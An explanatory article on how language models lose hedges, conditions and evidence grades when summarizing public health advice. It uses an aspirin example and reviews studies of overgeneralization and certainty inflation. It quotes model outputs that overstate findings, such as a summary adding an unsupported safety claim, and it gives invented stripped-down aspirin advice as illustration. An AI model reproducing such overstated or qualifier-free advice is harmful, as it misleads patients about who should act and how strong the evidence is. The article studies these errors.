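# How AI models lose or change hedges, conditions and evidence strength when they paraphrase public health advice

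## What hedges, conditions and evidence grades do in health advice

Public health advice tells people how to stay well, such as whether to have a screening test, take a daily pill or get a vaccine. Governments, expert panels and health charities issue it. Most of it does not apply to everyone, and the evidence behind it ranges from many large trials to almost nothing, so these bodies add qualifiers, meaning any wording that limits what they claim. Hedges are words such as "may" or "suggests" that lower the certainty of a claim. Conditions state whom the advice applies to and when. Other qualifiers include numbers and formal labels for the strength of the evidence.

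Many people now read public health advice that has been shortened or simplified by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the process, models often change how certain a claim sounds. Whether a change matters depends on the purpose of the original wording.

### Five kinds of qualifier

It helps to sort qualifiers by what they limit.

1. Hedges limit certainty. In an example from Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022), in *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, air-filled beds "may be better than" foam mattresses for healing pressure ulcers.
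2. Conditions and exceptions limit who should act, and when. Colorectal cancer screening is a case where age changes the advice: in the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*, the same service has a grade of B from 45 to 49, A from 50 to 75 and C after that.
3. Quantities and frequency words limit how large or how common an effect is: "5 fewer deaths per 100", "slightly", "rare".
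4. The strength of the causal claim limits what the evidence shows about cause. "People who take this drug have fewer strokes" reports a pattern, while "this drug prevents strokes" names the drug as the reason.
5. The force of the recommendation limits how hard the advice pushes. "You should have this test" and "consider having this test" can rest on the same study and still ask for different things.

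A single phrase can combine two kinds. For example, "adults with a 10% or greater risk" is a condition that contains a quantity. Evidence grades are formal labels for how well a claim or recommendation is supported. They are closer to rules for choosing the hedge or the force than to a sixth kind, and a reader needs to know two grading systems.

### GRADE and Cochrane's standard sentences

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome, such as deaths or hospital stays, separately. They lower the rating when the studies are prone to bias, disagree with one another, address a somewhat different question or leave a wide range of plausible effects, or when reviewers suspect that unfavorable results went unpublished.

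A rating is of little use to a reader who has never heard of GRADE. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, therefore worked out standard sentences that combine the certainty of a finding with its size. A selection:

| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces the outcome slightly | X results in little to no difference |
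| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces the outcome slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce the outcome slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

In this scheme, "may" signals low certainty. Deleting it moves the claim up two levels, to high certainty, and replacing it with "likely" moves it up one, to moderate. Words for the size of an effect are separate, so a rewrite that keeps "may" can still mislead by dropping "slightly".

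Santesso and colleagues illustrate the danger with a review of whether waiving surgical fees leads more people to have cataract operations. Uptake was 1.94 times as high without the fee, but the plausible range was 1.14 to 3.31 and the certainty of the evidence was low. If the reviewers reported the increase without the certainty, readers could conclude that waiving fees does raise uptake, which is not yet known.

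The vocabulary is a convention that its makers had trouble agreeing on. When Santesso and colleagues surveyed people who write and use reviews, at least half rejected "likely", "appears" and "suggests" for expressing low certainty. Some complained that even "may" was vague, since a reader could take it as "may or may not". The group dropped "appears" and kept "may" and "suggests". Someone who does not know the convention, or a model that does not follow it, could easily treat all four words as synonyms.

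Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews (studies that gather and weigh all the research on a question), bases its advice to authors partly on these sentences. Each review comes with a plain-language summary for readers without medical training. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness Using Transformer-Based Models* (Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording at the two ends of the range: "Intervention causes a large reduction/increase in outcome" for a large effect with high certainty, and "It is unclear if intervention has an effect on outcome" for very low certainty.

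Pitcher and colleagues ask people who write these summaries to give a sense of the quality of the evidence, state to whom the results apply, and mention when a finding holds only for a subgroup. They also tell them to avoid technical phrases such as "low-certainty evidence". This is sensible for lay readers, but without the label, a single "may" or "probably" can be all that remains of the rating in the key messages, which are the only part that some people read.

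Pitcher and colleagues also bar authors from recommending for or against a treatment, with a possible exception for reviews of diagnostic tests. Cochrane summaries therefore contain many hedges and quantities but almost no "should". Researchers who test models on these summaries can learn whether models keep "probably" when they rewrite, but can learn little about whether models preserve the strength of a recommendation.

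### The USPSTF's five grades

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an expert panel that issues recommendations on screening, counseling and preventive medication for people without symptoms. The panel judges the net benefit of a service, meaning its benefits minus its harms, and how certain that judgment is, then combines the two into a letter grade. Unlike GRADE's levels, this letter sets the force of the advice. The definitions below come from the USPSTF procedure manual. The counts come from *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026), which collected all 142 recommendations on the panel's website in May 2025.

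| Grade | Judgment | Advice to clinicians | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of substantial net benefit | Offer or provide | 14 |
| B | High certainty of moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of moderate to substantial net benefit | Offer or provide | 40 |
| C | At least moderate certainty of small net benefit | Offer to selected patients | 8 |
| D | Moderate or high certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm | Discourage | 22 |
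| I | Evidence insufficient to weigh benefits against harms | If offered, explain the uncertainty | 58 |

The letter grades also affect insurance coverage, because most US insurers must cover a service graded A or B at no cost to the patient (AcademyHealth, 2026, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*).

Grade I is the most common of the five grades, at about 41% of the list, and the easiest to get wrong. USPSTF calls it "a statement and not a recommendation". USPSTF earlier defined it, in *Standard Recommendation Language*, as meaning that the evidence was insufficient "to recommend for or against" routine use. The paraphrase "The Task Force does not recommend this test" is literally true of grade I, but nearly every reader will understand it as grade D.

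NIH's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements* lists ultrasound screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, in women aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked. Telling a woman in this group that experts advise for or against the scan would misinform her.

The two systems also treat weak evidence differently. A Cochrane review can still report a low-certainty finding using "may", whereas the USPSTF assigns grade I when certainty about net benefit is low, however large the benefit might be.

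### A worked example: aspirin and the first heart attack

USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (April 2022) has two recommendations on preventing cardiovascular disease (CVD), which here means chiefly heart attacks and strokes. For adults aged 40 to 59 whose risk of CVD over the next ten years is 10% or more, the decision to start low-dose aspirin "should be an individual one" (grade C). For adults aged 60 or older, the panel recommends against starting it (grade D).

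The statement is still in force in December 2026. Avalere Health's *What Does Another USPSTF Meeting Cancellation Mean for Preventive Care Recommendations?*, published in July, confirmed that existing recommendations remained in effect despite a long run of canceled meetings. According to AcademyHealth, when the panel met again in November, it considered three recommendations, on cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and perinatal depression.

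Almost every phrase in the statement is a qualifier of some kind.

| Wording | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "initiate" | Condition | Covers people who do not yet take aspirin |
| "primary prevention" | Condition | Excludes anyone with known CVD, such as a past heart attack or stroke |
| "aged 40 to 59 years"; "60 years or older" | Condition | Separates grade C from grade D |
| "10% or greater 10-year CVD risk" | Condition and quantity | Excludes younger adults at low risk |
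| "not at increased risk for bleeding" | Exception | Excludes people with, for example, past ulcers or medicines that promote bleeding |
| "low-dose" | Quantity | 100 mg a day or less; 81 mg is the usual US dose |
| "small" | Quantity | Gives the size of the net benefit |
| "moderate certainty" | Hedge | Marks the judgment as short of high certainty |
| "associated with" | Causal strength | Reports what the trials found |
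| "an individual one"; "recommends against" | Force | Leaves the choice open for one group and advises the other not to start |

Some of these conditions replace calculations from trial results, which are reported as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. USPSTF pooled trials of low-dose aspirin and found 12% lower odds of nonfatal heart attack (odds ratio 0.88) and 58% higher odds of major bleeding in the stomach or gut (odds ratio 1.58). It found no statistically significant effect on deaths.

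Neither ratio shows how many people aspirin helps or harms. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people would have a heart attack without aspirin. At an odds ratio of 0.88, aspirin would reduce that to about 89, preventing 11 heart attacks. If only 20 would have had one, aspirin would prevent two or three. This difference is the reason for the 10% threshold, and the age limit has a similar basis. Aspirin multiplies the risk of bleeding by roughly the same factor at any age, but older people bleed more often to begin with, so it causes more extra bleeds among them.

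A paraphrase can change the wording of a claim without misrepresenting the evidence. USPSTF wrote in its full statement that aspirin is "associated with" fewer heart attacks, and in its summary for clinicians that aspirin "reduces the risk". The evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign people to aspirin or no aspirin by chance and so can support the stronger verb. If the evidence had come only from observing people who chose to take aspirin, the same edit would have overstated it.

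Here is a faithful short version, invented for illustration:

> Low-dose aspirin lowers the chance of a first heart attack or stroke, but the overall benefit is probably small. If you are 40 to 59, have at least a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years and are not at raised risk of bleeding, decide with your clinician whether to start taking it. If you are 60 or older, do not start taking it to prevent a first heart attack or stroke.

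The table removes its qualifiers one at a time. These edits are invented as well, and no model produced them.

| Edit | What a reader might wrongly do |
|---|---|
| "probably" goes | Treat the question as closed and ignore later revisions |
| "the overall benefit is small" goes | Start a daily pill that the reader would have declined for so little gain |
| "lowers the chance of" becomes "prevents" | Feel protected and put off treatment for high blood pressure |
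| The bleeding exception goes | Start aspirin despite a past stomach ulcer |
| The 10% threshold goes | Start at 41, in good health, and take on a bleeding risk for almost no benefit |
| "decide with your clinician whether to start taking it" becomes "take it every day" | Start without asking anyone |
| "do not start taking it" becomes "do not take it" | Stop at 64, alone, after taking it since 52 |
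| "first" and the purpose "to prevent" go | Stop aspirin that a doctor prescribed after a heart attack |

What remains is fluent and confident:

> Low-dose aspirin prevents heart attacks and strokes. If you are 40 to 59, take it every day. If you are 60 or older, do not take it.

The last two edits are probably the most dangerous. The first of them removes only the idea of starting aspirin, but USPSTF explicitly warned that people who already take it should not stop without consulting their clinician, and noted that continuing in one's sixties is a different decision from starting then. Both edits push readers away from aspirin, while most of the others push them toward it. Losing a qualifier therefore broadens whatever the sentence was already advising, which does not always make a treatment look better.

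A paraphrase can also weaken advice. "If you are over 60, ask your doctor whether aspirin is right for you" turns a recommendation against starting aspirin into an open question, which is roughly what a grade C means.

People also lose details when they shorten the statement. The announcement in USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2022) fits both recommendations into one sentence. It keeps the ages, the word "start", the shared decision and the limit to a first heart attack or stroke. It replaces the 10% threshold with "higher risk" and omits the bleeding exception and the small size of the benefit. A reader with an old ulcer would have to learn of the exception from the clinician. Whether brevity justifies these changes is a matter of judgment, and scoring a model's paraphrase involves the same judgment.

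### Rewriting, summarizing and answering from memory

Studies of language models and health advice often mix three tasks. In rewriting, the model must put a text into other words, usually simpler ones, while keeping its content. In summarizing, it must shorten a text, so it has to leave something out. In answering from memory, it receives only a question and draws on what it learned in training.

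Johnson and Gaissmaier studied how models answer from memory. They asked models questions such as whether a 70-year-old man who has smoked should be screened for an aortic aneurysm, without including the USPSTF recommendations, and then compared the answers with those recommendations.

A model can lose a qualifier from a source it was given only when it rewrites or summarizes that source. Suppose a model answers from memory that people in their sixties at raised risk might consider aspirin. It may have softened the USPSTF's 2022 statement, or it may have repeated the panel's 2016 advice, which left the decision open for people aged 60 to 69 at that level of risk. It may also have followed the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, which hold that aspirin might be considered for select adults aged 40 to 70. The answer departs from current USPSTF advice in every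 case, but only the first involves a lost qualifier. The distinction is less clear for chatbots that search the web, because they are summarizing again once they have fetched the statement.

The prompt and the temperature setting affect results in all three tasks. The prompt is the text a user or researcher gives the model, including any instructions, such as a request to keep all exceptions. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At 0, the model picks the most likely word each time, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce one summary with the bleeding exception and another without it, so a single output is weak evidence about a model. Researchers cannot always remove this variation by setting the temperature to 0, because developers no longer let users adjust it on the newer reasoning models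 that Johnson and Gaissmaier tested in 2026.

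## The view that models make health claims sound surer and broader

One view is that when models summarize or paraphrase health claims, they tend to lose qualifiers in ways that make the claims broader and surer. A broader claim covers more people or situations than the source did, and a surer one leaves less room for doubt. These changes are separate, as two invented examples show. "Vitamin D may prevent falls" is broad but unsure, while "Vitamin D prevented falls in a trial of 300 women over 70" is narrow but sure.

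The best evidence that models broaden claims comes from summaries of research papers, while the best evidence that they make claims sound surer comes from rewrites of single sentences about science and chest X-rays. Neither includes public health guidance, and that gap matters more for some findings than for others.

### Broader claims in summaries of research

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full-length reports of clinical studies. Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. The researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025.

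Two coders read the claims about results in each text and looked for three features.

1. Generics. A generic is an unquantified present-tense claim about a whole group, such as "statins reduce strokes". A summary becomes broader when "most participants slept better" turns into "patients sleep better".
2. Present tense. "The drug lowered blood pressure" describes the people in one study. "The drug lowers blood pressure" extends the result to people outside it.
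3. Advice. "Patients on the diet had fewer heart attacks" reports a finding, and "patients should follow the diet" tells them what to do about it.

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text as generalized if it had at least one of these features and as restricted if it had none. They took the original as the standard, reasoning that a person who asks for a summary wants the source's conclusion, and did not assess whether the research justified the broader claim.

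One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also added a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

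The table shows how the six newer models summarized the 100 medical abstracts when the researchers simply asked for a summary. Twenty of the abstracts were already generalized, so a model could broaden at most 80 and narrow at most 20.

| Model | Generalized summaries, of 100 | Restricted abstracts made broader, of 80 | Generalized abstracts made narrower, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
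| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

Four times as many abstracts could be broadened as could be narrowed, so the raw counts make the bias look more uniform across models than it is. The percentages correct for this. LLaMA 3.3 broadened nearly nine-tenths of the abstracts it could have broadened and narrowed a tenth of those it could have narrowed, which is a strong bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both at about the same rate. The last column covers only 20 abstracts, so a difference of one or two summaries there means little.

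Among the older models, LLaMA 2 produced 51 generalized summaries of the same 100 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo 34 and Claude 2 19. Newer models did worse than older ones from the same company, except that ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The temperature setting and the wording of the request also changed the results. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies increased broadening in most models.

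Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the abstracts and the summaries by any of the three Claude models, and they suggest using Claude to summarize research. Claude has a large advantage over LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries, only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among six overgeneralizing models. The ChatGPT-4.5 result had a p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one) of 0.047, which is above the 0.025 cutoff that the paper's methods set for this comparison. Claude 3.7's total is also twice the number for the abstracts. The safer conclusion is that the Claude models broadened claims less than most of the models did, rather than not at all.

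### Why an odds ratio of 39 does not mean 39 times as many

Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion. This figure is an odds ratio and is easy to misread here.

Of the 100 abstracts, 20 were generalized and 80 were not, so the odds were 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Of LLaMA 3.3's summaries, 89 were generalized and 11 were not, so the odds were 89 ÷ 11, or about 8.1. The odds ratio from these raw counts is 8.1 ÷ 0.25, or about 32. The published odds ratio of 39 comes from a statistical model that also accounts for the prompt, the temperature and which abstract each summary came from.

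The number of generalized texts, however, rose from 20 to 89, about 4.5 times as many. It could have risen at most fivefold, since 20 was already a fifth of the total. The odds ratio is much larger because it also reflects the fall in restricted texts from 80 to 11, a factor of about 7.3. Multiplying the two factors gives an odds ratio of about 32.

For rare events the second factor is close to 1, so an odds ratio is nearly the same as "times as many". This works reasonably well for heart attacks among healthy adults, but not for generalized conclusions, which are common. A rise from 20% to 89% is alarming even without the larger figure that the odds ratio gives.

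### The comparison with expert summaries

Any short summary might broaden its source, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with people. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts briefly summarize new medical research for other clinicians. It had covered all 100 of the full-length clinical articles. The researchers collected 600 model summaries of the same articles: 400 from GPT-4 Turbo, used directly or through ChatGPT, and 100 each from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

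The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds that a model summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert summary, with a plausible range of 3.06 to 7.70. If half of the expert summaries had contained one, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 83% of the model summaries did, which is about 1.7 times the expert share, not nearly five times.

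The models also differed widely from one another. Based on the published coefficients, the odds of overgeneralizing, relative to the experts, were about 2 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers used it directly, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models. The experts were a demanding standard, since specialists writing for other specialists have less reason to exaggerate than, for example, a university press office. Still, they had a similar task and shortened the same articles without broadening the conclusions. This is the strongest evidence that a summary can be short without overgeneralizing.

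### What these shifts would mean for health advice

A shift can count as overgeneralization and still do little harm. In one published example, an abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with a lower incidence in adults with obesity, which changed the tense but kept the condition and the cautious verb. This case and the dulaglutide summary each count as one overgeneralization, though the second would harm a patient far more.

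Some harmful changes fall outside the three features. A study of women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional favorable factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers" the risk. The coders listed this as a change of tense, but it also turned an association into a cause, which is probably the more important change for a reader deciding how to live.

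The models rarely invented advice, the change that would worry a public health agency most. Peters and Chin-Yee counted each type of change in the four older models' summaries of all 200 abstracts. After a plain request, each model turned specific claims into generic ones in 13 to 53 summaries and past tense into present in 10 to 43. Each turned description into advice in only 3 to 6 summaries and did the reverse slightly more often, in 4 to 10.

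Unlike a typical trial report, the USPSTF's aspirin statement is already a recommendation in the present tense, so this coding would count it as generalized before any model rewrote it. A paraphrase could then drop the bleeding exception and the 10% threshold without changing the score. The tendency Peters and Chin-Yee found to drop details that limit a claim could well carry over to public health guidance, but their count of generalized texts could not detect it there.

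Their measure also does not capture certainty. They note that many of the broadened claims contained hedges such as "suggests" and "may". Testing whether models also remove hedges requires a different method.

### Certainty distortion and how to calculate it

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied whether a rewrite sounds as sure as its source. Suppose that c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete certainty. The change in certainty is then

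δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ is certainty inflation, a negative δ is certainty deflation, and a δ of zero means the rewrite kept the original level of certainty. Certainty distortion is the share of all rewrites in which δ is not zero. It is the sum of an upward part, the share with inflation, and a downward part, the share with deflation. If 40 of 100 rewrites sound surer than their sources, 20 sound less sure and 40 sound the same, distortion is 60%, and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 2.

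No instrument measures c(x) directly. Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare each rewrite with its source, without labels showing which was which. They report that its judgments matched the average human rating at least as well as a typical individual rater's did. The measure records how often certainty changes but not by how much, so replacing "may" with "probably" counts the same as replacing it with "does".

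The researchers used 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for hedged wording such as "suggests" or "compatible with". Models paraphrased sentences from both sets, and also rewrote findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified X-ray sentences for patients. One radiologist had listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. The model Qwen3 paraphrased this as saying the disease was the cause.

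The first four columns of the table show total certainty distortion in percent. The last two show the ratio of inflation to deflation, where a number above 1 means the model made claims surer more often than it made them less sure.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
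| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Belem and colleagues' headline figure, that distortion affects up to 75% of outputs, is Gemini's result on the news task and counts findings made to sound either surer or less sure. Gemini made 48.6% of the findings sound surer, which leaves 26.7% that it made sound less sure.

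Most of the ratios, except some for GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, support the view that models inflate certainty. Those two models inflated and deflated scientific claims about equally often, and Llama 3.3 deflated X-ray sentences considerably more often than it inflated them. The same Llama model had the worst record in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, where it broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts it could have. A model can evidently make claims much broader without making them surer on average, so its score on one measure doesn't reliably predict its score on the other.

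The column for patients is probably the most relevant to readers of health advice, since much of what people ask models to do with medical text is simplify it for lay readers. Four of the five models distorted certainty less when they simplified X-ray sentences than when they paraphrased them. Models therefore seem able to put at least a single sentence into plain language without making it less cautious.

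The news results are more open to objection, because newspapers prefer confident claims and the models may only have been following the instruction to imitate them. Claude and Gemini adopted journalistic openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". As a rough check, Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news sentences that people had written about the same findings, and found distortion in 23.9% of them, about half the lowest model figure. They stress that this was not a controlled comparison. The human sentences came from real articles, whose writers may have had other information and aims. Still, newspaper style cannot explain the distortion that appeared when models only had to paraphrase.

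### Hedged claims are the most exposed

An average over all sentences understates the problem for advice based on weak evidence. Belem and colleagues sorted the scientific findings by how certain they originally sounded. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered that of 20% to 50% of the most certain findings.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence has more room to become stronger than weaker, and a very confident one has more room to become weaker. If that were the whole explanation, models should strengthen tentative sentences about as often as they weaken confident ones when the two groups are the same size, and in most cases they did not. Similarly, models strengthened 25% to 30% of the uncertain X-ray sentences and weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite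 also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that were already confident.

If models treated the low-certainty "may" sentences in Cochrane summaries as they treated these scientific findings, the claims with the weakest support would be the most likely to end up sounding too certain. However, Belem and colleagues did not test sentences with the GRADE wording, and a model might handle a fixed formula better than the varied hedges of ordinary scientific prose.

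### Larger models and whole documents

The five models in the main test were mostly small and cheap. The researchers also gave larger models the news and X-ray paraphrasing tasks to see whether size helped. The table shows the most capable model they tried from each company. Each deflation figure is the total minus the inflation figure.

| Model | News: surer | News: less sure | X-ray: surer | X-ray: less sure |
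|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Claude improved most with model size. Its total distortion on the news task fell from 74.8% in the smallest model to 55.7% in the largest. Gemini's fell from 75.3% to 69.5%, and GPT's rose slightly, from 44.3% to 46.1%. On X-ray sentences, larger models were not consistently better.

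Whether GPT-5.4 more often weakened or strengthened claims depended on the material. It weakened scientific claims twice as often as it strengthened them, but it strengthened X-ray findings almost six times as often as it weakened them. A test on news writing alone would have made it look too cautious. These three models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones had overtaken them by December, so the exact figures may not describe the tools people now use.

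Because few people ask a model to rewrite a single sentence, Belem and colleagues also tested models on whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts from the social and life sciences and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim in the original with its counterpart in the model's text, then compared the two.

Distortion was less common than in single sentences, affecting 15.0% to 24.8% of matched claims in the abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% in the X-ray reports. But in the abstracts it was far more one-sided. Every model inflated claims more often than it deflated them, from 3.1 times as often for GPT-5.4-nano to 11.3 times for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama 3.3, which had been balanced on single scientific sentences, inflated claims 3.6 times as often as it deflated them. In the X-ray reports, the ratio of inflation to deflation ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

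The abstracts resemble a Cochrane summary or an evidence report more closely than Belem and colleagues' other materials do, so this result is stronger support for the inflation view than the sentence-level ratios are. It is also less secure, because the researchers checked the sentence judge against 129 people but did no comparable check of the document version. They describe these results as initial evidence. The method can also miss distortion, because a claim that the summary leaves out entirely has no match to compare it with. A summary that reports a benefit faithfully but omits a separate sentence about weak evidence could look undistorted.

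Shortening a text gives a model an opportunity to drop hedges, which often look dispensable, but Belem and colleagues found that differences in length did not fully explain the inflation. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese medical videos on YouTube with shortened versions. The shortened versions tended to have fewer conversational hedges, the sort that speakers use when they hesitate. Formal hedges increased, but by less than conversational hedges fell. Some of the lost hedges may have been habits of speech, since not every "I think" reflects doubt about the evidence. However, a doctor talking to a camera may express doubt only through conversational hedges.

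### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Health information often goes through several rounds of summary. A health agency summarizes a review, a website summarizes the agency's advice, and a chatbot summarizes the website. If models make a claim sound a little surer each time, the changes could add up.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most distortion appeared in the first paraphrase and changed little afterwards. For X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 20% of them surer than the original after one paraphrase and about 40% after five. Across the models, inflation grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth versions. Deflation barely changed and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

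The 40% is the share of sentences that became surer, not a measure of how much surer each one became. Not every round of paraphrasing did as much damage as the first. If each had inflated a fifth of the sentences that were still intact, about 67% would have been surer than the original after five rounds. The lower figure suggests that some sentences lose their hedges easily while others keep them through repeated rewriting, or that a later version sometimes restores what an earlier one removed.

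The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty as the scientific findings (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54). Successive paraphrases therefore had more to remove, which may explain why inflation continued in the X-ray sentences but leveled off in the findings. Health guidance with many hedges and exceptions might follow the X-ray pattern. The study did not test chains in which different models, or people and models, took turns paraphrasing, although text is usually passed along that way.

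### Uncertainty that never reaches the answer

The remaining evidence comes from tasks other than rewriting. It bears on a broader version of this view, that people who rely on models for health information hear too little about what experts do not know.

*Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025) looks at cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2019 to 2022. It covers the ten on which Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, spent the most in 2022. The FDA's reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about the drugs' trials. For nine of the ten drugs, they were unsure how far the results applied to other patients. In public health advice, a limit on who a result applies to counts as a condition.

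The researchers then asked four models how well each drug worked. GPT-4 mentioned 4 of the 38 uncertainties, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 mentioned 3 each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned 2. A short answer to a general question cannot list every weakness of a trial, so the researchers also asked directly whether anything was uncertain about how well the drug worked. The counts rose only to 8 for GPT-4, 6 for Llama, and 5 each for Gemini and Claude. Most of the models gave much the same vague uncertainties for every drug.

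That last observation is perhaps the most useful for public health. A caveat that fits every drug gives a patient no information about this one, yet a researcher who only counted hedges would credit the model for it. The study is a limited test of lost qualifiers because the models answered from memory, without the FDA documents. Some of the uncertainties also dated from the time of approval, and later research may have settled them.

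In another test, models had to judge the evidence themselves. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, each comparing an outcome under two treatments. Models read the studies that the reviewers had used, in full or as abstracts, and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

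The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the Cochrane reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60.4%. As a group, the models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They tended to avoid that answer and often picked a more definite one that seemed plausible. Telling the models to consider the design and quality of each study did not remove the problem.

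Accuracy also rose with the certainty rating that the reviewers had given the evidence. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. These results alone do not prove overconfidence, because questions with weak or conflicting evidence are harder. The models' preference for definite answers is more direct evidence. It concerns the stage before paraphrase, deciding how strong the wording should be. A model that errs toward definite answers at this stage will write an overconfident summary even if it never deletes a hedge. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

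### Caveats in chatbot answers

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller et al., 2026), the most widely reported study of chatbots and health misinformation, seems to support the same view. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok). Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers somewhat or highly problematic. The researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, so ordinary questions would probably produce a lower figure.

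The study's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, says the chatbots answered with confidence and "few caveats or disclaimers". But 179 of the 250 answers (72%) recommended consulting a health professional or other expert, based on the study's counts as reported in Ticong (2026), *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. Out of 50 answers each, the count was 44 for Gemini, 38 for DeepSeek, 37 for Grok, 32 for Meta AI and 28 for ChatGPT.

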